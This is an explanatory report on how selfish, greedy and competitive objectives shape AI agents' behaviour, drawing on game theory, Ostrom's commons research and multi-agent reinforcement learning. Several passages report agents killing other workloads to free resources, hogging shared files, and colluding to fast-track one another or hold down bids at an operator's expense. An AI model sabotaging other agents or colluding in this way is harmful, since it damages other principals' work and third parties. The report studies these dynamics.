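# Selfish and Competitive Objectives in AI Agents: When They Lead to Conflict and Whether Cooperation Can Be Built In

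## What does it mean for an AI agent to be selfish, greedy or competitive?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues an objective over many steps with little supervision. It may write and run code, place orders, set prices or negotiate, usually on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. When several agents use the same machines or trade in the same market, each one's choices change what the others can get, so an objective that is harmless in an agent working alone can cause considerable harm when other agents are involved. Researchers study this problem with concepts from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Their evidence comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn together by trial and error, and more recently from language models that play economic games, run simulated businesses and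 share computer systems.

Researchers in this area tend to blur "selfish", "greedy" and "competitive", and an invented example helps to distinguish them. Two coding agents, A and B, work for different principals and share one machine for ten hours a night. Each agent is most productive in its first hours. It finishes 3 tasks in two hours, 5 in four, 6 in five and 7 in eight. Suppose A controls the schedule tonight. It can split the time evenly, take eight hours and leave B two, or take eight hours and spend four of them on jobs that do nothing but crash everything B runs.

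Real systems already put AI agents in competition for limited resources. In *RSI Arena* (2026), ten research agents ran their jobs on one cluster of 64 graphics processors (GPUs). Each agent could hold up to 16 GPUs, so giving all ten their maximum would have taken 160. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) made coding agents with private deadlines bid for time on a single machine. The paper also cites earlier cases in which agents held shared files for too long or killed another workload to free a resource.

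### Four objectives

What A should do depends on what its objective counts. A payoff is the value of a result to one agent, measured here in finished tasks and elsewhere in points, profit or training reward. If p stands for payoff, a single formula covers most of the possibilities:

u_i = p_i + w·p_j

Agent i picks whatever maximizes its objective, u_i. Its own payoff is p_i, the other agent's payoff is p_j, and w is the weight the objective puts on p_j.

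| A's choice | A's tasks | B's tasks | u at w = 0 | u at w = −1 | u at w = +1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split evenly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| Take eight hours | 7 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| Take eight hours and crash B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When w = 0, the objective is self-interested, so A takes the eight hours regardless of B's loss. A negative w makes the objective competitive. At w = −1, A maximises its own payoff minus B's, so it gives up two tasks of its own to make B lose three. A positive w makes the objective cooperative, and at w = +1 A splits the night with B.

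The sign of w determines what kind of objective A has, but whether that objective changes A's behavior depends on the available payoffs. In this example, A switches to the even split only when w is above 1/3, and to sabotage only when w is below −2/3. Between those values, A makes the same choice whether it is mildly friendly, indifferent or mildly hostile.

The formula comes from social psychology. *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (2019) traces it to work by Messick and McClintock in 1968 on "social value orientation", the weight a person puts on other people's payoffs relative to their own. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) applies the same sum to learning agents. The psychologists' version also weights one's own payoff. Fixing that weight at 1, as here, is simpler but excludes two extremes, a pure altruist that gives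 its own payoff no weight and an agent that would accept any loss to hurt its rival. *The Impact of Social Value Orientation on Nash Equilibria* (2024) includes both by writing the orientation as an angle whose tangent is w.

Greed is a separate matter, because it concerns time. A discount factor d, between 0 and 1, measures how much later payoffs count: tomorrow's tasks count d times as much as tonight's, those of the night after d² times, and so on. An agent with w = 0 and d = 0 maximises its own payoff now. Suppose that once A has grabbed the eight hours, B disputes the schedule on every later night, and each agent loses an hour to the dispute and finishes 5 tasks. Grabbing then brings A 7 tasks once and 5 a night from then on, against a steady 6 for sharing. A purely self-interested A does better to share whenever d is above 1/2. So greedy agents and patient ones can behave quite differently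 even though neither gives B any weight at all. (Patience is no guarantee of good behaviour, of course. An agent with a high d and a negative w might sacrifice its own output for weeks to ruin a rival.)

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tried something close to this contrast with agents built on Google's Gemini Pro. The agents bid for shares of one resource, and each paid its bid and received a share in proportion to it. When the researchers instructed each agent to maximise its net utility for the current round only, play settled at the Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation an agent might face. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) describe each strategy in a Nash equilibrium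 as a best response to the rest.

An equilibrium is not necessarily good for the agents in it. If two bidders each value the whole resource at 2, each bids 0.5 in equilibrium and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each would still get half the resource but would earn 0.9. These lower bids are not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its bid to about 0.35 and earn about 1.2 while the other stayed at 0.1.

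Yao and colleagues found that prompting the agents to maximise total utility over all rounds was not enough to get them to the low bids. The agents changed their bids slowly, and their final bids depended on their random first moves. They reached the low bids under a third prompt, which explained that lowering bids together would benefit everyone and advised each agent to match a cooperative opponent and punish an exploitative one. Because this prompt supplied the strategy along with the objective, the result is weaker evidence of spontaneous cooperation than it first appears.

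### Where such an objective comes from

The most literal source is the training reward. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies the reward that the agent learns to increase, so w can be set explicitly in code. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018), two agents bargained over how to divide a set of items. The "selfish" agents received only their own reward, while the "prosocial" ones received the sum of both agents' rewards. These correspond to w = 0 and w = 1 in the formula above, respectively.

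With language models, an instruction in the prompt can do a similar job. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses a prompt stating that both agents are independently trying to maximise their own total points. *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (Phelps and Russell, 2023) gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and self-interested personas. The model's choices matched these personas to some extent, more clearly in the dictator game, where one player divides a sum and the other has no say, than in repeated rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, the standard two-player conflict between private gain and joint benefit. The paper also describes an experiment by Horton in which the line "You only care about your own payoff" changed the choices of a newer GPT-3 model but not those of older ones. These models are several generations out of date, so the findings are a poor guide to how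 well current ones comply, but they show that the objective an agent acts on can differ from the one it was instructed to pursue.

An agent can act as if it had an objective that nobody wrote down. Language models learn from human text and may pick up people's habits in conflict from it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points to vengefulness and to "fixed-pie error", the mistaken belief that whatever one side gains the other must lose. A model that has absorbed that error may treat a rival's loss as its own gain even when the prompt is neutral. But human text could just as well raise w, since people seldom keep the whole sum in the dictator-game experiments that Phelps and Russell review.

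The remaining source is selection. Developers keep the agents that perform best, and users do the same when they switch products. Hammond and colleagues argue that when performance is measured relative to other agents, one agent's loss becomes another's gain, and selection may favour traits such as aggression and deception. A developer who runs A against B and keeps whichever wins by more has in effect set w to −1, whatever the prompt contains. But if A only has to finish ahead, the eight-hour grab already achieves that, and sabotage is wasted effort. And in a field of ten, an agent that spends resources to cripple one rival also helps the other eight, which spend nothing.

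All of these influences can act on one agent at once, and they may conflict. For example, a model that tends to divide things fairly, because of the text it learned from, may be prompted to maximise profit and then compete for its place on a leaderboard.

Calling an AI agent "selfish" describes an objective with w near 0, or behaviour that fits one, and makes no claim about feelings or motives. Hammond and colleagues warn against anthropomorphising AI systems, but hold that it is increasingly meaningful to ascribe dispositions to them. The narrow usage also prevents the common mistake of reading indifference as malice. Indifference is enough to make an agent kill another workload to free up memory, because the memory is useful and the other agent's work has no weight. Only an agent that harms itself to do the damage, with no later benefit to itself, gives grounds for inferring a negative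 w.

### Failure to cooperate, destruction and collusion

A and B are in a mixed-motive situation, meaning that their interests partly coincide and partly clash. Both do better with an even split than with a nightly dispute, but each would do better still with eight hours to itself. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) gives the example of footballers who all want their team to win but also earn a bonus for each goal they score. According to Hammond and colleagues, the vast majority of real strategic interactions are mixed-motive.

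However, objectives can change the situation. If A and B both have w = −1, then A maximises p_A − p_B and B maximises p_B − p_A, which always add up to zero. The machine and the tasks are the same, but the agents are now in a contest where neither can gain from cooperating. For example, a change that gives both agents two more tasks raises neither agent's objective. If both have w = +1, their objectives are identical and they no longer conflict.

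When agents with clashing interests meet, three different things can go wrong, and writers on the subject don't always keep them separate. One is a failure to cooperate, in which the agents miss a gain they could have had, as when A and B finish 5 tasks each on a disputed night when they could have finished 6. Agents can fail this way without being selfish. Hammond and colleagues trained two models on the driving rules of different countries, one to yield to emergency vehicles by moving right and the other by moving left. Although both models had the same goal, the pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the models without that training.

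Destruction is worse because it removes value, for example by crashing jobs, ruining a resource or sabotaging work. When A crashes B's jobs, the night's total falls from 12 tasks to 5. The eight-hour grab is a borderline case. It wrecks nobody's work, but B loses three tasks and A gains only one, so the total falls from 12 to 10. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any mixed-motive outcome in which some agent could have done better without making another worse off. That covers the disputed night and the sabotage but not the grab, because B can only gain there at A's expense. Some destruction may even support cooperation. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) notes that punishment lowers the combined reward of the punisher and the punished, because both lose by it. But punishment can also make defection (serving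 oneself at the group's expense) unprofitable.

Collusion is cooperation that succeeds at the expense of people or agents outside the group. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had agents compete for a limited supply of cheap GPU hours and observed pairs that tacitly fast-tracked each other while the rest waited. The low bids in the experiment by Yao and colleagues can also be seen as collusion. When two bidders go from 0.5 to 0.1, they split the resource as before, and their joint gain of 0.8 is money that the operator no longer receives. The researchers call the result a social optimum, which is correct if only the bidders' payoffs are counted. Whether a given w is cooperative therefore depends on whose payoffs are counted. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) made the general point in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* that agents can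 use skill at cooperation to exclude others.

### From objective to behaviour

A self-interested agent cooperates whenever it benefits from doing so, so we can't infer from w = 0 alone that an agent will defect. Dasgupta and Musolesi even define cooperation as self-interested agents acting in ways that jointly improve the group's welfare. In the experiments by Kumar and colleagues, one agent accepted a worse slot and explained that it would "bank the goodwill" for a later stage when it needed the machine more, which is how an agent with w = 0 and a high d behaves. Another agent is harder to classify. It kept an old bargain to its own disadvantage because "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment". Such arrangements required memory that carried over from one task to the next, but an agent would need that memory whether it was cooperating for later returns or honouring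 a rule for its own sake.

Generous play doesn't establish that an agent has a positive w, either. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that language models are surprisingly cooperative in games that reward self-interest, but surprisingly poor at games that require coordination. Most of the models in those studies had no added reasoning methods or tools, so this result may not hold for newer agents. Yao and colleagues fitted a weight of this kind to their agents' bids, and it shrank as the last round approached and fell almost to zero as soon as an opponent broke the pattern of play. A self-interested agent that cooperates only while it expects something back would behave in much the same way. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to change the payoffs, for instance by removing the later rounds or hiding the agent's choice from its partner, and see whether the agent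 still shares.

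## When does pursuing one's own payoff leave everyone worse off?

Removing the later rounds is a revealing test because they may be a self-interested agent's only reason to cooperate. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which the police hold two suspects, A and B, separately, and each can confess or stay silent. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both confess than if they both stay silent. In the table below, "cooperate" means staying silent and "defect" means confessing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

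| | B cooperates | B defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so game theorists call defection A's dominant choice. B faces the same payoffs, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating. They defect even if both foresee this result, because either one would get 0 instead of 1 by cooperating alone. In theory, exchanging promises to cooperate doesn't help either, because even if A trusts B to keep its promise, A still gains 2 by breaking its own.

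Agents can face this problem without being selfish in the everyday sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that the members of a group who rationally pursue any goals at all may each achieve less than if they had not done so. Two agents that work for different charities, and count only the people their own charity helps, could face exactly the payoffs in the table above. The dilemma requires only that the agents value different things, as agents that faithfully serve different principals normally do.

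### How repetition changes the answer

Now suppose A and B play this game every day, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If A keeps cooperating, it earns 3 a day, which is worth 3 + 3d + 3d² and so on, or 3/(1 − d) in total. If A defects today, it earns 5 once and 1 a day from tomorrow, worth 5 + d/(1 − d). Cooperation is at least as good when

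3/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

A patient agent with d = 0.9 gets 30 from cooperating and 14 from defecting, so it cooperates. A greedy agent with d = 0.3 gets about 4.3 from cooperating and 5.4 from defecting, so it defects, even though both agents care only about their own payoff (w = 0). The minimum d that sustains cooperation also depends on how severe the punishment is. If mutual defection gave each agent 2 instead of 1, d would have to be at least 2/3.

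The discount factor can also stand for the chance that the two will meet again. A patient agent that expects a 60% chance of never dealing with B after today has an effective d of at most 0.4, and it defects for the same reason a greedy one does. A known last round is worse still. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both defect there. That makes the second-to-last round the last one that could matter, and the reasoning runs back to the first. Willis and colleagues give this backward induction as the reason why cooperation can often be an equilibrium only if the game has no fixed end. (The bidding agents that grew less generous as the last round approached followed the same logic to some extent.)

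Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Two agents that always defect are also in equilibrium, however patient they are, because neither gains by being the first to cooperate. A family of results called the folk theorem shows that endless repetition creates infinitely many equilibria. Willis and colleagues stress that the bad equilibria remain alongside the new ones, and that the players may disagree about which of the good ones to adopt. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, add that for learning agents mutual defection can be a stronger attractor than cooperation, even when the agents remember the previous round.

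Grim trigger also can't recover from mistakes. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, cooperation lasts about 50 rounds on average and then never returns. Tit for tat is more forgiving because it cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made it famous around 1980 with two computer tournaments, in which programs played the repeated game against one another for total points. Tit for tat was the simplest entry in the first tournament and won it. It also won the second, larger tournament, which had 62 entries from experts and hobbyists.

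A forgiving strategy is easier to exploit, though. Against tit for tat, an agent can defect once, accept one round of retaliation and then go back to cooperating. It earns 5 and 0 over those two rounds instead of 3 and 3, which is better for it whenever d is below 2/3. So an agent with d = 0.6 would cooperate with a grim partner but defect against a tit-for-tat one. Two tit-for-tat players also do worse after a single slip, because they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 a round instead of 3. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that the best reply to a committed tit-for-tat player is to cooperate in every round, so by their standard two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium.

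### A shared fishery

A shared resource raises the same problem with more players and a stock that can run out. Suppose five fishers share a lake that starts with 100 fish, the most it can hold. The fish left at the end of each month double in number by the start of the next, up to that limit. If each fisher takes 10 a month, 50 remain, the stock returns to 100, and they can repeat this indefinitely. If each takes 20 in the first month, none are left to breed. Each fisher then gets 20 fish for the year instead of 120.

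The free-for-all is still stable. If the other four take 20 each, a fisher who takes only 10 leaves 10 in the lake. Those double to 20, and an equal share of them is 4, so the fisher ends up with 14 fish instead of the 20 they could have taken at the start.

Restraint is harder to keep up. When the other four take 10 each, 60 fish remain, and the fifth fisher could take all of them if the boat is big enough. Catching 10 a month forever is worth 10/(1 − d), so restraint matches or beats taking 60 now only if d is at least 5/6, or about 0.83. With n fishers who split the sustainable catch equally, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1), which is 2/3 for two fishers and about 0.91 for ten. A larger group needs more patience because each member's share of the future catch is smaller, while a member who takes everything can still get more than 50 fish today.

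Taking ten extra fish just once is enough to empty the lake, unless somebody cuts back afterwards. If one fisher takes 20 in the first month and everyone then goes back to 10, the stock at the start of each month is 100, 80, 60 and then 20, and the last fish are caught in the fourth month.

The best-known statement of the argument is the ecologist Garrett Hardin's *Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), which describes a hypothetical pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal receives all the proceeds, which Hardin put at nearly +1. The loss from overgrazing is −1, but all the herdsmen share it, so he bears only a fraction. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals. Hardin concluded, "Freedom in a commons brings ruin to all." He took the scenario from the economist William Forster Lloyd, who, according to Econlib's *Tragedy of the Commons*, asked in 1832 why cattle on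 English common land were so "puny and stunted".

Hardin's numbers need a small correction. If an extra animal gains its owner 1 and does total damage of 1, the group breaks even, so there is no tragedy yet. Let the total damage be c, shared equally among n herdsmen. The owner gains by adding the animal whenever c/n is below 1, but the group loses whenever c is above 1. Self-interest therefore leaves the group worse off when c is greater than 1 but less than n. When c is below 1, the extra animal benefits the group as a whole. Hardin made much the same point with a different example: a plainsman who killed a bison only for its tongue did little harm when the herds were vast, but the same act would appal people once only a few thousand were left. Similarly, a research agent that takes 16 GPUs does little harm on an idle cluster, but does harm when ten agents want 160 GPUs in total and the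 cluster has 64.

For land, Hardin's remedy was private property. For air and water, which nobody can fence, he proposed coercive laws or taxes. He put no faith in conscience, on the grounds that people who heed an appeal to have fewer children will leave fewer descendants than people who ignore it. (His real subject was population growth, and his conclusions there are far more contentious than his arithmetic.)

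### Ostrom's reply

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying what users of such resources actually do. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (Ostrom, 2009), describes a review of existing case studies that covered 44 groups of inshore fishers. Thirty-three had informal rules about who could fish where and how much, and 11 had no organisation. None had a government manager. Of 25 irrigation systems run by farmers, 18 performed well.

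We can't infer from these figures how often communities succeed in general. Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies to find a small set with enough detail, and resources that collapsed early may never have been studied. A group can also have rules that don't work. But the cases are enough to refute the claim that users are always trapped, which is how many people had read Hardin.

Ostrom disputed the assumption that the players can't change the game, not the arithmetic of the pasture. She pointed out that police keep prisoners apart on purpose, whereas nobody keeps fishers from talking. The self-organised groups she studied had all decided who could use the resource and how to allocate it, and their members monitored one another and penalised rule-breakers. In the groups that lasted, penalties typically started very low and rose with repeated offences. Her team found no group that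 used grim trigger, the strategy on which many of the theoretical arguments rest.

In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, eight people divided tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared one that paid less as the group put more into it. The best total for the group was 36 tokens in the shared investment, and the Nash equilibrium was 64. Without communication, people put in even more than 64, so they did worse than the theory of selfish players predicts. When they could talk face to face, Ostrom reports, they overharvested less and earned more, although nobody enforced their agreements. That contradicts the argument that promises are worthless. Ostrom and her colleagues accepted that the selfish model describes people reasonably well when they are strangers who can't talk. Software agents from different developers may well be in that position unless someone gives them a way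 to communicate and a reason to trust the messages they receive.

### Relative payoff is a worse objective than own payoff

So far every agent has had w = 0. Now let each agent count the other's gain as a loss, with k for the strength of the rivalry:

u_i = p_i − k·p_j

This is the earlier formula with k = −w. The agents play the same repeated game with the same payoffs, but each now judges the results by u. When A defects on a cooperating B, A's objective is still 5, because B gets nothing. Mutual cooperation falls to 3 − 3k and mutual defection to 1 − k. Putting these into the threshold for grim trigger gives

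d ≥ (5 − (3 − 3k)) / (5 − (1 − k)) = (2 + 3k)/(4 + k)

| | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A defects, B cooperates | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Both cooperate | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Both defect | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A cooperates, B defects | 0 | −2.5 | −5 |
| Least d that sustains cooperation | 0.5 | about 0.78 | 1 |

The threshold rises because rivalry shrinks the reward for cooperating without changing the temptation. At k = 1, the two objectives always add up to zero, as they did in the contest over the machine, and no amount of patience sustains cooperation because d is always less than 1. A positive weight lowers the threshold, which reaches zero at w = 2/3, where the agents cooperate even in a single round.

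Tit for tat, which won Axelrod's tournaments, never defects first and never defects more often than its opponent, so the best it can do in a match is tie. It won because its matches produced a lot of points for both sides. If Axelrod had scored each entry by its margin over its opponents, tit for tat could not have scored above zero.

Rivalry can also create a dilemma in games where self-interest alone does not. In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between stag and hare. If both hunt stag, they get 4 each. A hunter who chooses hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts stag alone gets 0. Willis and colleagues count the stag hunt as a social dilemma, but it doesn't meet this report's stricter definition, because a hunter whose partner hunts stag gains nothing by switching to hare. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A selfish hunter only needs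 to trust the other enough, since hunting stag has at least as high an expected payoff as hunting hare if the chance that the partner hunts stag is at least 3/4.

If each rivalrous hunter subtracts k times the partner's payoff from their own, joint hunting is worth 4 − 4k to each. Deserting for a hare is worth 3, because the abandoned partner gets nothing. Desertion is therefore the better choice whenever k is above 1/4, and for k between 1/4 and 1 the hunters rank the four outcomes as players do in a prisoner's dilemma. The amount of meat available hasn't changed, and neither hunter gains any from the other's loss, but joint hunting is no longer an equilibrium. A smaller k also makes cooperation harder, because each hunter must be more confident that the partner will turn up. The required probability is 3/(4 − 4k), which rises from 75% at k = 0 to 83% at k = 0.1.

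Everything so far concerns two agents. In 1991 the political scientist Duncan Snidal studied the same issue among states, whose rivalry for relative gains many scholars considered a major obstacle to cooperation. He agreed for two states, but argued that the effect is much smaller when the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and smaller again with more than two competitors. To illustrate the last point, suppose A compares itself with the average of nine rivals, at k = 1. B's payoff then enters A's objective with a weight of only −1/9. The threshold for cooperating with B falls from 1 to about 0.57, since A and B both gain relative to the other eight by working together.

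Snidal's point about other games only partly applies to the stag hunt, where a k of 0.3 is enough to end joint hunting. A later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), left the matter in dispute. In it, Joseph Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the argument he meant to answer. The dilution certainly depends on how an agent chooses its rivals. If A compares itself only with the agent one place above it on a leaderboard, the two-player case applies again.

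### Where self-interest does little harm, or some good

Hardin was arguing against Adam Smith's "invisible hand", the idea that people who seek only their own gain may promote the public interest without meaning to. He granted that Smith never claimed this was always true. It is often true of price competition, because the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma that benefits the buyers.

Two sellers offer a product that costs 4 to make. Sixty buyers would pay up to 10 for one unit, and another forty would pay up to 6. If both sellers charge 10, they sell to the first sixty and make 180 each. If one cuts its price to 9, it gets all sixty buyers and makes 300, while the other makes nothing. If both charge 9, they make 150 each, and each has a reason to go lower. In a single round, the undercutting stops only when the price is close to 4. The sellers lose nearly all their profit, but the buyers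 gain more than the sellers lose because the other forty can now afford the product. The total value of the trade rises from 360 to 440. Ostrom rejected the selfish model for social dilemmas but accepted that its predictions about competitive markets are well tested.

Repetition helped the prisoners cooperate, but it hurts these buyers because it helps the sellers keep prices high. A seller who undercuts very slightly earns nearly 360 once, then nothing if the other responds with a permanent price war. Keeping the price at 10 earns 180 a round, so patient sellers can sustain the high price whenever d is at least 0.5. With the objective p_i − k·p_j, that threshold becomes (1 + k)/2, so sellers who want to beat each other find it harder to collude, which benefits buyers. A competitive objective is worse for the agents that have it, but whether it is worse for society depends on who else is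 affected.

Traffic is a case where selfishness does cause a loss, but often a modest one. Two roads lead from a suburb to a town. The first always takes an hour. The second takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers who use it. The second is never slower, so selfish drivers all take it and everyone spends an hour on the road. If half of them took the first road, they would spend an hour as before, while the other half got through in 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes. Selfish driving costs a third more than the optimum. (The two-road model goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, although according to *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls* (2013) he used it to argue for taxing industries with decreasing returns, and the traffic problem came later.)

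Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that when delays are linear, the total travel time of selfish drivers is at most 4/3 of the minimum on any network. Linear means that each road's travel time is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. Researchers call the ratio between the worst equilibrium and the optimum the price of anarchy. If every road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, with no constant part, selfish drivers reach the optimum.

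The loss arises because selfish drivers consider their own travel time but ignore the small delay they add for everyone already on the road. Roughgarden and Tardos show that selfish drivers would choose the optimum if they had to count both. On the second road, the two add up to 2x hours, which equals the first road's one hour when half the drivers use the second road.

The same effect can make an improvement leave everyone worse off. In Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes. Each route has one stretch that always takes an hour and another that takes x hours, where x is the fraction of all drivers using it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes an hour and a half. Then the city opens an instant shortcut that lets drivers combine the two stretches that slow with traffic. Every driver takes it, and each trip now takes two hours. No driver can save time by switching back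 alone.

The 4/3 bound depends on two conditions that matter for AI agents. First, each driver must be a negligible part of the traffic. *Lecture 15—Price of Anarchy* (Sakos, 2025) shows that the bound rises to 5/2 when a limited number of users each send a whole unit over a single route, and a few large agents on a shared network resemble that case more closely. Second, delays must be linear, but computer systems often run smoothly until they are almost full and then slow down sharply. If the second road takes x^10 hours instead of x, it is quick until nearly everyone is on it. Selfish drivers still all take it and spend an hour, while the best plan sends about 21% of them to the first road and cuts the average to roughly 17 minutes. With steeper curves, the ratio grows without limit. The weaker guarantee that remains is that selfish drivers never spend more time in total than a perfect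 dispatcher would need for twice the traffic.

Roughgarden and Tardos also assume that drivers are "selfish (but not malicious)", so their bounds don't cover an agent that would accept a longer trip to delay a rival.

### What decides between harm and benefit

The drivers, the fishers and the sellers are all purely self-interested, so the objective alone can't explain such different results. The results depend mostly on how an agent's choice affects everyone else. Catching an extra fish or adding a car to a crowded road harms others, and the agent isn't charged for that harm. A price cut hurts the rival seller, but once both sellers have cut prices, the buyers gain at least as much as the two sellers lose. If the agent had to pay for its effect on others, through a toll or a fee for machine time, self-interest would lead it to the optimum or close to it.

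The harm an agent does to others depends on how heavily the shared resource is already used. Near a limit, such as a full disk or a harvested population that can barely reproduce, taking slightly too much can hurt others far more than it helps the agent, and the damage may be permanent. Short trials on lightly loaded systems are therefore a poor guide, because an agent that is harmless at half capacity may do severe damage at 95% with the same objective.

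Even when each agent's choices do great harm to the others that it doesn't bear itself, self-interested agents can avoid the loss if they are patient, expect to meet again and can tell who defected. Ostrom's evidence shows that being able to talk and set their own rules also helps a great deal. However, the same conditions help sellers keep prices high. Giving agents memory and a private channel makes both kinds of cooperation easier, and the theory offers no way to get only the good kind without taking account of the people outside the group.

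A selfish agent stops when it has nothing more to gain, and a small charge or a better alternative is enough to divert it. A competitive agent, however, will give up an amount g of its own payoff whenever doing so reduces its rival's payoff by more than g/k, where k is the weight it gives to the rival's loss. At k = 0.5, it will give up 1 unit of payoff to destroy anything worth more than 2 to its rival, even on an idle machine with room for both.

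## What do agents learn when they are rewarded only for their own score?

The prisoners and fishers above knew the rules of their game and could work out the result of each choice, but a reinforcement-learning agent has to learn those results by trial and error. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns what the agent observes into a probability for each possible action. At first those probabilities are more or less random.

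Independent learning is the simplest way to train several such agents together. Each agent plays with its current policy, records its own rewards, and makes the actions that led to better-than-usual rewards a little more likely, repeating this thousands or millions of times. The other agents are learning in the same way, but the procedure treats them as part of the environment and doesn't represent them as learners, or even as agents.

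### Why learners find defection first

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects), and each starts by cooperating half the time. A averages 1.5 when it cooperates and 3 when it defects, so its next update makes defection more likely. A's defection lowers B's average from 4 to 0.5, but this loss doesn't affect A's update, which uses only A's own rewards.

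B's updates push it towards defection too, which changes what A is learning to respond to. *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Wong, Bäck and colleagues, 2022) calls this the moving-target problem: the best policy for one agent changes as the other agents' policies change. Here those changes only lower the scores. Once B cooperates 10% of the time, A gets 0.3 by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. The two agents start with an average of 2.25 each and end with 1, even though every update improved an agent's score against what the other was doing at the time.

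Agents that remember the previous round could do better, because their possible policies include tit for tat. But reciprocity only pays if the partner already reciprocates. Say B cooperates with probability a after A has cooperated, and with probability b after A has defected. Over a long game, A averages 3a a round by always cooperating and 1 + 4b by always defecting, so steady cooperation is better only if

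3a > 1 + 4b

When both agents start with random behaviour, B cooperates about half the time whatever A does, so A averages 3 points by defecting and 1.5 by cooperating. Even if B always cooperated after A cooperated, it would have to punish more than half of A's defections before A gained by cooperating. B has no reason to start punishing defection while A's behaviour doesn't respond to it, and meanwhile both agents learn to defect in every situation.

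Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this under conditions very favourable to cooperation. Their agents remembered the last round, began each game as if both had just cooperated, and could represent the strategies tit for tat and grim trigger. Each round had only a 5% chance of being the last. The agents still cooperated reliably only when the researchers made the reward for defecting so small that cooperating was the better move even in a single round. According to the paper, human subjects find cooperative strategies at comparable payoffs.

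Noisy feedback doesn't explain the defection either. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) gave independent learners the exact direction in which to adjust their policies, with no sampling error. The learners still ended up in mutual defection, scoring about −2 a round in that version of the game.

(Evolution in a large population can escape this trap. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that a tit-for-tat newcomer loses only one round to each defector it meets but gains for a long time whenever it meets another newcomer. Two agents that learn only from each other have no such newcomers.)

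### Gathering and Wolfpack

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent cooperates or defects with a single move. In real dilemmas, it also has to learn how to cooperate or defect, and one may be much harder to learn than the other. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues built two small video games to study this (*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, 2017), and much of the later work follows their approach.

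In the game Gathering, two agents collect apples for 1 point each, and a collected apple grows back after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time but earn the shooter no points. The researchers trained pairs of independent learners for 40 million steps at different settings. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or removals were long, and much less when apples were plentiful or removals were short.

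An example with invented numbers shows the incentive. If ten apples grow back every hundred steps and one agent could pick them all, removing the rival for a hundred steps raises the shooter's harvest from five apples to ten, minus any it failed to pick while aiming. If apples grow back faster than one agent can pick them, the shooter gains nothing by removing the rival. The agents' objective had w = 0 throughout, so attacking helped an agent only because the rival was eating apples it could have picked itself.

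In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. Either wolf can catch it alone, but both earn more if they are close together when it is caught. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for joint captures was larger, and also when "close together" covered a greater distance. They learned two ways to cooperate. In some runs they met first and then hunted together, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

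Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less inclined to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour takes skill in each game. In Gathering, it is hitting a moving rival, since picking apples peacefully hardly depends on the rival. In Wolfpack, it is hunting together. So extra capacity made the agents better at whichever profitable behaviour was harder to learn, and we can't infer from this whether more capable agents are generally more or less selfish. The networks were also tiny by today's standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units by default.

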